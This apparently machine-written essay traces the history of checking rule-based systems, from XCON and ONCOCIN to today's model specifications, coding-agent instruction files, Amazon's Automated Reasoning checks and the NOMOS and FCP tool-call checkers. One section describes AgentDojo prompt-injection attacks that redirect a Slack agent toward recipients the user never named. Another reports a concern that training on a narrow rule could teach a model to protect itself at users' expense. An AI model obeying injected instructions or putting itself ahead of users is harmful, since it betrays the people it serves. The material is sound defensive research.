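A year later the rule base was nearly twice as large. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put it at 6,200 rules after seven years, with about half of them changing every year, or some 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

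XCON was hard to change partly because of how its programmers controlled the order of events. Production rules have no fixed sequence, so the programmers added conditions to control when each rule could run. A typical rule first checked that the program was currently putting modules into a box, then tested something about the hardware. A newcomer could not easily tell which conditions expressed knowledge about computers and which only controlled the order, so it was hard to predict what an edit would affect.

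DEC responded with RIME, a new rule language, and began rewriting XCON in it. The name stood for "R1's implicit made explicit", R1 being XCON's original name. RIME required programmers to declare what each rule was for, such as proposing a possible next step, ruling one out or carrying one out. This could reduce the work each change took, but not the number of changes, which depended on DEC's products.

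### Rules left as text

The most common method today is to write rules in ordinary language and let a learned system interpret them. Model developers publish model specifications, which describe how a model should behave, and use them in training and evaluation. Companies that build on a model write system prompts, and programmers keep instruction files in their projects. Rule writers do not have to learn a formal language, and one sentence can express what might have taken a knowledge engineer days to encode. But the rules are no longer interpreted uniformly, and how often models obey them has to be measured.

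Rule writers still have to decide what to fix as a rule and what to leave to the model's judgement. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) settles conflicts through a chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes hard rules, mostly prohibitions concerning catastrophic risks, physical harm and the law, that bind users and developers alike. Below them is a larger set of defaults, each labelled with what it takes to override it. The model may pick up a preferred tone from context, but it should depart from its default of truthfulness and objectivity only on an explicit instruction. For grey areas, the spec lists considerations to weigh. For example, an agent whose next action has side effects should prefer reversible steps and avoid unpleasant surprises, and balance this against getting the job done.

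*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's approach, which relies more on judgement. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as never assisting an attack with biological weapons. For nearly everything else, it explains what matters and why, and leaves Claude to weigh it. Even among Claude's main priorities, a higher-ranked one carries more weight but does not always prevail. The constitution reserves firm rules for cases where errors would be so serious that predictability becomes critical, where the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model.

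OpenAI argues that intelligence alone cannot determine which trade-offs are right. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no text to dispute and no way to tell a fault from an intended behaviour. Anthropic accepts that relying on judgement makes behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. It still prefers judgement, first because it considers Claude capable enough to be trusted with it, as an experienced professional would be.

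Anthropic's second reason has no counterpart in the older literature. In an expert system, a bad rule did harm when its condition was met. Anthropic's concern is that training a model on a bad rule, even a narrow one that looks harmless, can change its behaviour in cases the rule doesn't cover. A model that learns to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn more generally to protect itself at the expense of the people it talks to. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding, not as an established result.

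OpenAI's labelled defaults give an evaluator more to test against when judging whether an agent is under control. But Anthropic's absolute prohibitions have the advantage that Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing, because they only restrict what it does. XCON couldn't refuse, because it had to deliver a configuration.

Unlike XCON's rules, these texts can also become outdated while the task stays the same, because developers now replace the model that interprets them several times a year. For example, the Model Spec advised earlier models to show their working before answering a hard calculation. Later models learned to do this in training, so they no longer needed the advice.

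### Instruction files for coding agents

The best evidence on upkeep comes from instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which tell a coding agent how to build and test a project, which conventions to follow and what to leave alone. *Agent READMEs* (2025) studied 2,303 of these files and found them long and hard to read but actively maintained, more like configuration than ordinary documentation.

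In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 3,387 files from 1,000 software projects and could follow individual edits in 448 of them. Those edits added 4,297 headed sections and deleted 1,099, and additions outnumbered deletions for all 16 kinds of content. Yet 40.4% of the 448 files had only one recorded change. The records cover changes that coding agents submitted, so they probably miss many edits that people made directly, and a file with a single change may still be correct. On average across the formats, only 27% of files had a section on when to update them, and only 19% named an owner or contact, whereas XCON had a named person for each kind of fault.

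Many projects keep several files because different agents read different formats. In Dawarich, a location-tracking program, one file told agents to check JavaScript with Prettier, while another required a different tool, Biome. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic and found that 16.1% would lead agents to act differently, though an agent could follow both sections in every pair. About half of all the pairs covered different parts of a project, where a difference may be deliberate.

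Treude and Baltes checked 356 projects and found that in 23.0% of them an instruction file seemed to mention code that had since disappeared (*When Instruction Files Go Stale*, 2026). *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a file in the project for OpenAI's own agent contained, for 24 days, an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. The paper also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, presents these files to the model with a notice that the instructions override its default behaviour and that it must follow them exactly.

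An outdated rule can mislead agents. When researchers constructed conflicts between a rules file and the surrounding code, agents followed the file. In one test, an old rule specified floating-point numbers for amounts of money, which can introduce rounding errors. The agents complied, although the existing code used whole cents.

It is less clear whether the files make agents better at their work. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four models on programming tasks with and without them. Files generated by an agent lowered the success rate by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on another, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files raised costs by 20% or more, largely because agents followed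 their instructions and so explored and tested more. A later experiment with two agents, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no effect on success. The agents failed because they wrote faulty code, not because they lacked knowledge of the project. The effect on cost is disputed, since *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding* (2026) found that agents ran for less time and produced less output with a file than without one.

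These results are weak evidence against using instruction files to control agents. The experiments counted a task as a success if the code passed its tests, and a rule such as "never edit this folder" can matter a great deal to a project without affecting the tests. Unlike XCON, which could not configure anything without its rules, a coding agent can already program and needs the file mainly for choices that differ from one project to the next. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to include only requirements that the project's ordinary documentation lacks.

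### Translating policy text into logic

The other current method brings back formal rules and has a language model write them. Amazon sells it as Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) explains how it works.

First, a language model reads the policy in pieces and writes variables and rules, mostly in if-then form. The program then combines the pieces and merges variables that appear to mean the same thing. A document of 274 pages produced 1,467 rules, about three times as many as MYCIN had. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the documentation from Amazon's cloud division, uses a rule on parental leave as its example:

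$$\text{isFullTime} \land (\text{tenureMonths} > 12) \Rightarrow \text{eligibleForParentalLeave}$$

Each variable has a description in plain words, and AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. If the description of *tenureMonths* is only "how long the employee has worked", a model may mistranslate an employee's mention of two years. A better description specifies complete months of continuous employment and gives 24 as the value for two years.

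A full-time employee who has worked at the company for 18 months asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that she is eligible. Several language models separately translate the exchange into premises (*isFullTime* is true, *tenureMonths* is 18) and a claim (*eligibleForParentalLeave* is true). The program compares the translations and calculates a confidence score from the share that agree in meaning. If the score is below a threshold, the program reports that the text is ambiguous. By default, the threshold requires all the models to agree.

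Otherwise the translation goes to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. With *M* for the policy's rules, *P* for the premises and *C* for the claim, the main verdicts are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{valid:}\quad & M \land P \models C\\
\text{invalid:}\quad & M \land P \models \neg C\\
\text{satisfiable:}\quad & \text{neither of these}
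\end{aligned}$$

The sign ⊨ means that the right side must be true whenever the left side is. To establish that an answer is valid, the solver looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false, and shows that there is none. The leave rule gives these results:

| Employee | Chatbot's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | Valid |
| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | Invalid |
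| Part-time, 18 months | Not eligible | Satisfiable |

The last row may be surprising, because most readers of a handbook that grants leave to full-time staff after a year would conclude that part-time staff do not get it. The formal rule grants leave to full-time staff after a year but does not specify whether anyone else gets it, and the solver cannot determine whether the company meant to exclude the others.

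### What the solver's proof covers

The solver is a uniform interpreter, like MYCIN's, and its proofs are correct for the formulas it receives, but it doesn't detect mistakes in those formulas. Suppose the employee has been with the company for 18 months but went full-time only six months ago. By the description above, *tenureMonths* is still 18, so all the models may agree on the translation and the solver will prove that she is eligible. That answer is wrong if the company meant a year of full-time work.

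A verdict applies only to what the models translated, so text that no variable covers is another gap. In an AWS example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the verdict can be valid. The service will probably list the words "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, so an application has to read that list as well as the verdict.

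An and colleagues measured the whole process on 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies, each run three times, using rules that no person had checked. They report a soundness of 99.4%, defined as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions, including refusals to approve. A checker that never approved anything would therefore score 100%. In 1,689 decisions, the service approved 179 answers, of which 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. It approved only 14.9% of the correct answers.

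Language models that simply judged the answers, where three had to agree, approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Amazon's method approved two thirds fewer wrong answers, but also fewer than half as many correct ones. Amazon argues that this trade-off is justified for regulated businesses, where an unapproved answer can go back for revision or to a member of staff.

Research outside Amazon also identifies translation as the main difficulty. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling call accurate formulation the key challenge in combining language models with logical solvers. In their method, a language model writes concrete examples of a problem, and the solver checks them against the general formulas. Knowledge engineers did something similar when they tested their draft rules on cases.

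In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) tested only the translation of natural language into logical formulas. They counted a formula as correct only if a solver proved it equivalent to a reference answer. A small model they trained for the task translated 44.1% of logic problems correctly on the first attempt, and 55.2% in at least one of ten attempts. The largest current models would probably do much better.

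The same work is relevant to Amazon's confidence score, which uses agreement as a sign of accuracy. In a separate comparison, Hou and colleagues grouped ten translations by meaning. A translation picked at random was right 24.1% of the time, compared with 25.9% for one picked from the largest group. Agreement among different models may be more informative than agreement among ten attempts by one small model, but models trained on similar text can share the same misreading.

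### Where the bottleneck is now

Knowledge that is already in books has become easy to turn into rules. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) had language models write facts on chosen topics, such as the author H. P. Lovecraft, in the logic programming language Prolog. Of the 250 facts they checked, 99.2% were correct, and they estimated with 95% confidence that the true rate was at least 90.6%.

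Models do worse at working out what a particular group of people wants. Shanto and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write instruction files, guided by examples from other projects, and compared 278 sections with what the developers had written. Only 19.4% fully preserved the developers' intent. Another 61.2% preserved part of it, typically the general purpose without some of the conditions, and the rest were missing. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a current agent that could read the whole project would surely recover more. But if a team has never written a convention down and it can't be inferred from the code, somebody has to interview the team, as people did with the older methods.

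Even a written policy can be ambiguous. An and colleagues translated the refund policy of the airline Ryanair and had a person correct the result. The policy offered a possible refund for flights at least five hours late, but didn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it. It also left unclear what happens when someone dies on the day of travel rather than before it. A general rule denied refunds to people who missed a flight that operated, but exceptions, such as being denied boarding, were listed much further on. The translation had turned the rule and its exceptions into absolute rules that contradicted each other. A better translator could connect the exceptions to the rule, but only the airline can decide who gets a refund for a late flight.

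The corrections were worth the several hours they took. They raised the share of correct answers that the service approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The test contained only 18 answers that should have failed, and about two thirds of the questions may have influenced the corrections, so the lack of wrong approvals is not strong evidence.

Amazon has built tools to help with this work. One is a report that links every rule to the sentences it came from, so that an expert who does not read logic can check it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces two more. One revises a policy until it passes a customer's tests, and the other rewrites variable descriptions that cause ambiguity. A person still has to know the right answers to the tests. Rewriting a description until the models produce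 the same reading is also risky, because the company may not have intended that reading.

Eliciting rules used to take the most skilled labour, but much of that work is now automatic wherever a written source exists. The bottleneck is now mainly confirming what the rules mean, which still requires someone with the authority to decide and must be repeated whenever the policy changes. DEC already had a similar problem by 1987, when it had thousands of working rules and trouble changing them safely. If the 1,467 rules from Amazon's long document changed at the same rate as XCON's, someone would have to confirm about 14 of them every week.

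## Checking the rules for contradictions and gaps

Someone who confirms 14 rules a week will probably read them one at a time. But two rules that each look correct can contradict each other, and nobody can spot a situation that no rule covers by reading a single rule. From 1982 on, builders of expert systems wrote programs that search a whole rule set for these problems. The table lists the five main patterns these programs looked for, with example rules for a customer-service agent.

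| Pattern | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two rules apply in the same situation and give incompatible results | "Refunds over 100 dollars need approval" and "premium customers' refunds never need approval" |
| Redundancy | Two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result | Two departments each add the rule that refunds over 100 dollars need approval |
| Subsumption | Two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions | "Refunds over 100 dollars need approval" and "refunds over 100 dollars on electronics need approval" |
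| Circularity | Rules depend on each other in a loop | A refund requires an accepted return, and accepting a return requires a refund |
| Missing rule | A situation needs a result and no rule supplies one | There are rules for refunds above and below 100 dollars, but none for exactly 100 |

Preece's 1994 survey, *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, calls such patterns anomalies because they are suspicious but may be harmless or intended. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, notes that of the first three patterns, only a conflict is sure to be an error. A duplicate rule does no harm in a program that stops at the first rule that applies, at least until someone edits only one copy. A program that adds up evidence, as MYCIN did, counts the same evidence twice if a rule is duplicated. Subsumption can be deliberate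 in such a program, if an expert wants the more specific case to carry a little more weight.

### The ONCOCIN checker

Suwa and colleagues wrote their checker for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic about patients on experimental treatments. Each rule sets one parameter, such as a dose, in a stated context, such as one drug within a particular combination of drugs. The checker first groups the rules that set the same parameter in the same context. For each group, it collects the conditions that the rules test, builds a table with a row for every combination of their values, and enters the rules that apply in each row.

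The published example has seven rules for the dose of Cytoxan, a drug in a combination called CVP. The rules test whether the patient's blood counts are good enough for a full dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle since significant radiation. The last two are cycle numbers, but 1 is the only number that appears in the rules, so the program groups all the others together. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

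| | Blood counts good enough | First cycle of chemotherapy | First cycle since radiation | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80, default 76 | |
| C2 | No | Yes | Yes | 667, 67 | Redundancy |
| C3 | Yes | Yes | No | Default 76 | |
| C4 | No | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| C5 | Yes | No | Yes | 82, default 76 | |
| C6 | No | No | Yes | 600, 69 | Conflict |
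| C7 | Yes | No | No | Default 76 | |
| C8 | No | No | No | None | Missing rule |

In C6, rule 600 sets the dose at 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface or at the previous dose, whichever is lower. Rule 69 starts from the same figure but reduces it because of the patient's blood counts. ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, so the patient's dose would depend on which of the two it tried first. Rules 667 and 67 set the same reduced dose in C2, so one of them is unnecessary.

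No rule covers C4 or C8. In both, the blood counts warrant a lower dose and the cycle is not the first since radiation, so one new rule could cover both. The checker writes the conditions of a missing rule in English and leaves the dose blank for the cancer specialist to fill in.

Rule 76 raises the previous dose by 50 milligrams per square metre whenever the blood counts are good enough. In C1 it therefore gives a different dose from rule 80, which sets the dose to 250. The checker does not report a conflict, because rule 76 is a default rule, and ONCOCIN tries default rules only after all the normal rules have failed. Whether two rules conflict depends on the interpreter that runs them as well as on their wording. A checker that did not account for ONCOCIN's order would have reported a false conflict.

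The table grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no conditions already give 1,024 rows. Some rows describe cases that do not occur. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe give the example of pregnant men in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the article. An expert therefore has to review the reports and reject those that do not matter.

The team ran the checker while still writing ONCOCIN's rules. It found missing rules that the specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, mostly because somebody had given a rule the wrong context and so put it in the wrong table. The team noticed from one meaningless combination that several yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single condition. Engineers and doctors both found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules. The article gives no count of the errors, so it is hard to judge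 how much the checker helped.

### Contradictions that run through several rules

ONCOCIN's checker compares rules that set the same value, but rules with different conclusions can also contradict each other. In an example from Preece, one rule makes every teaching assistant a member of staff, another makes every enrolled teaching assistant a student, and the experts have declared that nobody can be both staff and a student. Any enrolled teaching assistant therefore triggers a contradiction, even though the rules look unrelated. In a large rule base, the path from the inputs to the two incompatible conclusions can pass through many rules.

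*Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed that extended this search. CHECK looks for circular chains of rules and for several signs of a gap, including conditions that nothing in the system can satisfy, conclusions that the system can never reach, and values outside the permitted list. It also draws a chart of which rules depend on which.

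KB-Reducer, a program Allen Ginsberg wrote at AT&T Bell Labs in 1987, computes the smallest sets of inputs that lead to each conclusion. These sets are called environments. If one rule derives *q* from the input *p* and another derives *r* from *q*, then *p* alone is an environment for *r*. When an environment for one conclusion contains an environment for an incompatible conclusion, the same inputs produce both, and KB-Reducer reports a contradiction. It starts with the rules that depend only on inputs and works upwards level by level. Rules that form a loop have no level, so the program also detects circular rules.

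This method can be very expensive. An environment can require an input to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so *n* inputs allow up to

$$3^n$$

environments. With 25 inputs that is about 847 billion. Ginsberg argued that real systems would rarely come near this, because somebody would first have to write rules that distinguish all those cases. A full check of one base of 570 rules produced 35,000 environments and took 10 hours of processor time. A later version found faults in systems at Boeing. None of the seven systems that Boeing had checked by the time of Preece's survey showed the worst case, but the tool was still very expensive to run.

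COVER, from Concordia University in Montréal and Bell Canada, groups its checks by how much computation they need. The fastest go through the rules once and find conditions that nothing can satisfy and rules whose conclusions are never used. The next group compares rules in pairs, so the computation grows with the square of the number of rules. The slowest checks follow whole chains of rules. Running the faster checks first also makes the reports clearer, because one duplicated rule would otherwise reappear as an anomaly in every chain that uses it.

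Preece reports results from applying COVER to systems at Bell Canada, NASA, 3M and the British health services. The checks that took the least work to run found the highest percentage of faults. This is probably the most useful result in the older literature for someone with a new rule set and limited time. It suggests first checking whether each rule can work at all.

The builders of these tools acknowledged the tools' limits. Preece calls anomalies "merely symptoms of probable faults", which a person still has to diagnose. For example, two rules that looked contradictory might never run in the same situation, because many real systems, including XCON, relied on the order in which rules ran. Checkers could also miss gaps, because they had only the existing rules to go by. COVER looked for gaps only among conditions that some rule already combined, because trying every combination would have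 produced too many meaningless reports. If no rule connected a drug's dose with the patient's kidney function, COVER might therefore not report that one was missing. Preece regards this as a limit of all such programs, since they contain no knowledge of the world that the rules describe.

### Conflicts in a model specification

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar plan to OpenAI's Model Spec in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. Their system, VeriSpec, keeps each rule in English because translating rules into logic tends to lose defaults, exceptions and the differences between "may", "should" and "must". It records when each rule applies, what it requires, its level of authority and any passages needed to interpret it.

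The spec yielded 405 rules, which make 81,810 pairs. To avoid comparing every pair, VeriSpec forms 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules that have related topics and the same level of authority, much as ONCOCIN's checker grouped rules by the value they set. Rules at different levels need no comparison, because the spec's chain of command decides which one prevails. So, like the overlap between rules 76 and 80, a conflict between levels is not an error.

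Leaving authority aside, two rules conflict by Xie and colleagues' definition if

$$\exists s\;\big[\,P_1(s)\land P_2(s)\land \neg\exists b\,\big(Q_1(s,b)\land Q_2(s,b)\big)\big]$$

Here *s* is a situation, *b* a response, *P* the condition under which a rule applies, and *Q* what the rule requires. Two rules conflict if there is a situation where both apply and no response satisfies both. Claude Opus 5, a language model, examined each group five times. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply and why no response can satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the spec resolves the conflict.

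This produced 13 candidates for about $56, and two reviewers accepted five of them. In one, a developer wants only the translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", because another program will read the output. One rule forbids adding comments to such output, while another requires the model to point out false premises. In another case, a local law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to mention the omission. The spec requires the model to obey local law, but also to tell the user whenever the law has caused an omission. OpenAI's developers responded positively and began discussing the findings internally.

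Requiring evidence made a large difference. When Xie and colleagues used the same groups but asked for conflicts without requiring evidence, the model reported 221, and the reviewers accepted three. When a model received the whole document, the reviewers rejected every report, often because the model had overlooked a nearby exception.

At least one of the five accepted conflicts may not meet the definition above. One passage permits the model to be polite to avoid worsening a person's worries about their self-image, and another prohibits flattery. When a user who has put her child at risk asks to hear that she is not a bad mother, the model can withhold the reassurance without breaking either rule, because the first passage permits politeness but does not require it.

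VeriSpec also gives a much weaker guarantee than ONCOCIN's checker when it finds no conflict. ONCOCIN's checker went through every combination in a table of rules, so if it found no conflict, none existed among those rules. VeriSpec relies on a language model to find conflicts within a group of rules in five attempts, and the model can miss some. The fifth attempt was still adding candidates to the list, so a sixth might have added more. VeriSpec does not look for missing rules, and it could not do so as ONCOCIN's checker did, because nobody can list every situation that a general-purpose model will meet.

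### Disagreement between models as a symptom

Another method examines how models behave before turning to the text. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, reasoned that models trained on an ambiguous or contradictory specification receive inconsistent signals and will make different choices. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as diplomatic cooperation. Language models then wrote requests in which serving one value in a pair would harm the other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph, with no caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will halve computing costs.

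Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered over 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). With *r* for these scores and *v*₁ and *v*₂ for the two values, the disagreement on a request is the larger of two standard deviations:

$$D=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\mathrm{SD}\big(r^{v}_1,\dots,r^{v}_{12}\big)$$

In over 70,000 cases most of the models diverged strongly.

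To test whether disagreement between models is linked to flaws in a text, Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. If all five answers fail, perhaps no answer could have complied. By the judges' majority vote, all five failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate was 0.7% in the lowest range of disagreement and 9.7% in the highest.

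Zhang and colleagues conclude that disagreement strongly predicts problems in a specification. Disagreement does help decide which requests a person should read first. But even in the highest range of disagreement, the judges found at least one answer that complied with the spec about 90% of the time. Most strong disagreement therefore doesn't come from contradictions of the kind the ONCOCIN checker looked for. The models may have chosen differently where the spec leaves a choice, or some may have broken the spec.

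Xie and colleagues object that the evidence is indirect and can mislead in both directions. OpenAI changes its models and its spec on separate schedules, and outsiders don't know which version of the spec a given model learned from. The other seven models in the study come from companies that don't train on OpenAI's spec, so their answers reveal little about it. Two models may also disagree because one is less capable, and a contradiction that every model resolves in the same way causes no disagreement.

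The judges also disagreed with each other. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly because they interpreted the spec's wording differently. For example, a parent wanted a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer complied because it contained nothing false, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual.

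Philosophers of law call such words open-textured: their meaning is clear in typical cases but unsettled in borderline ones. They are the main reason the older method fails for a whole model specification. ONCOCIN's doctors could answer yes or no for every column of the table. Under the Model Spec, models should take an objective point of view. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, to which one model's answer emphasized fairness and another's the market. They doubt that a truly neutral answer always exists in such cases. A column headed "objective" would have no agreed entry for that question, so nobody could complete the table. Stress-testing can still be useful for finding the words that need a definition or an example.

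### Checking rules for tool calls

Rules about tool calls are easier to check, because the tools and their arguments form a fixed list. The *NOMOS* system (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to extract such rules from a written policy, then checks them with ordinary code. Each rule combines a condition from a fixed vocabulary with the tools the rule guards. The checker needs only the rule, the tool definitions and two small tables. One table lists the tools that can change each condition, and the other lists the arguments each condition uses.

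Yu and colleagues tested this on policies for an airline and a shop. The shop's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools needed to authenticate them, so no conversation could proceed. This is circularity in the older sense, and NOMOS repairs it by exempting the lookup tools from the rule. Other extracted rules checked an argument that the tool did not have or depended on a tool that did not exist, and CHECK was already searching for conditions of this kind in 1987.

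Such defects affected 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop. In a separate experiment without the checks, 8 of 14 finished airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. A more capable language model produced two of the same kinds of defect. All the checks together take milliseconds and need no logical solver, which agrees with COVER's finding about the simplest checks.

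NOMOS looks for deadlock one rule at a time, so it accepts two rules that each block the tool the other one needs. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem. Older programs such as COVER addressed this by searching along chains of rules, which NOMOS does not do. Another recent system, FORGE, offers checks for contradiction, redundancy and subsumption, but Yu and colleagues note that its developers do not report how often these checks find anything. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks can also reveal a contradictory policy, by returning the verdict "impossible".

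A rule can pass every static check and still be wrong. A telephone company's policy required the agent to make sure that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The extracted rule instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. It passed the static checks because it used a real condition and a real tool. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made during successful runs.

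### The repair that stopped the attacks and most of the work

In the NOMOS paper, Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which some of the text an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. In one group of tasks, the agent works in Slack, a workplace messaging service. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and had NOMOS extract rules from it. One rule was supposed to block actions aimed at recipients the user had not named.

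The condition in that rule read an argument called "recipient". The tools for inviting people and posting in channels use names such as "user" and "channel" instead, so the condition was never true for them and the rule never blocked them. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 tests. NOMOS detected the mismatch from the tool definitions alone. It replaced the condition with a broader one that checks whichever argument holds the target, and successful attacks fell to zero.

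At the same time, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, or from 12 of 21 tasks to 3. Without any rules, the agent completed 90.5%.

The repaired rule worked exactly as written. But people who use an assistant in Slack often want it to act on things they have not named, such as summarising an article that Bob posted and sending the summary to the team. The agent has to find the article's address by reading messages. It also finds an attacker's address by reading, so checking whether the user named the target cannot distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues conclude that no adjustment within this rule can prevent the loss of completed work. In banking tasks, where users mostly name the person they want to pay or have paid that person before, the rules reduced completed work only from 79.2% to 70.8%.

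Before the repair, the rule had seemed to interfere fairly little with ordinary work, partly because it never took effect on some tools. The static check could find this fault, but it could not predict what the repaired rule would do, because that depends on how people use Slack. Preece described this limit in a case where correcting a real fault made the system much less useful. Anyone who repairs a rule should therefore test the system again on ordinary work as well as on attacks.

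### A contradiction in the order of events

Some conflicts appear only over several steps. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) presents the Formal Context Protocol, a method for checking AI output against the original request. One test case is an assistant that handles returns for an online shop. It has seven tools, a "Talk to a human" button, and eleven rules. Shashank planted one contradiction and five ambiguities in the rules.

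Language models separately translate the rules into a formal language, so that they cannot copy each other's mistakes. A solver then looks for a sequence of inputs for which no sequence of outputs satisfies all the rules. The solver found the planted contradiction in 0.18 seconds, before the agent had run. The contradiction arises if the customer presses the button in the first turn, because one rule then requires an immediate handoff to a person, while another requires the assistant to ask whether there is anything else before it ends the conversation.

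Shashank proves that any conflict the search reports is a real conflict in the formal version of the rules. But the search can miss conflicts, so finding none does not prove that a set of rules is consistent.

Three Claude models then played the assistant in 18 runs. They departed from the literal rules only at the planted contradiction and at one of the ambiguities, and all three did so in the same way. Shashank also gave three models ten programming tasks, each with a planted contradiction, and all three resolved it the same way in nine of them. A check that looked for disagreement between models would have missed those nine contradictions. All the models came from one company, so a more varied group might have disagreed more often, but the problem Xie and colleagues raised clearly occurs in practice.

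As with Amazon's checks, the proofs cover only the formal version of the rules. Shashank calls the match between that version and what the rules' author meant "fidelity", and no software can decide it. When two independent translations differ, the protocol produces a concrete example on which they give different results and presents it to the rules' author.

Two translations can also share a mistake. One programming task concerned a gift card with a $500 limit and a $5 bonus on large payments. Both translators and the three models that wrote the code counted the bonus towards the limit, so the translations and the programs all rejected a payment of $495.01 that the literal text allows. The protocol certified that all three programs followed the rule, although they broke it. Shashank later removed the error by adding a third translator, which was told to use the reading that the others had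 not chosen.

### What a clean result establishes

A clean table in ONCOCIN showed which dose a doctor would see, because the interpreter would use a normal rule if it was the only one that applied in a row. Whether that dose was right for the patient was still a medical question. Checking rules can also predict behaviour when ordinary code applies them to tool calls. For a carefully written harness around the returns assistant, Shashank proved that eight of the nine rules the method could check hold whatever the model produces. The ninth is one side of the planted contradiction, so no harness could satisfy all nine.

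If the rules in a prompt or model specification passed a perfect consistency check, every situation would have a compliant response, but the model might still not produce it. An evaluator learns more from finding a contradiction, because no model can comply in that situation, however well its developers train it. It would then be a mistake to count the failure against the model or to train it harder on the same text. Somebody with authority over the rules has to decide which rule takes priority.

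Shashank also analysed a plain version of the returns assistant, whose harness runs every tool call the model proposes. In that version, every checkable rule holds only if the model follows it. The first violation the solver found was a $406 refund in the opening turn, and resolving the contradiction about handoffs would not have prevented it.

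## Enforcing the rules while the agent runs

The harness in that plain version could have stopped the $406 refund by checking each tool call against the rules before running it. Such runtime enforcement moves a rule from the prompt, where it only influences the model, into a program that decides whether an action happens. Security engineers worked out in the 1970s what makes such a check reliable, and by 2000 researchers had proved which rules it can enforce.

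### Anderson's three conditions

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Barriers around the machine could keep outsiders away, but Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered a malicious user who already has an account and can write programs. Such a program may attempt anything. Anderson therefore put the protection in a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a device or another program. In the simplest design, the monitor consults a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in each cell. It has to meet three conditions:

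1. The programs it controls cannot tamper with it.
2. Every access passes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

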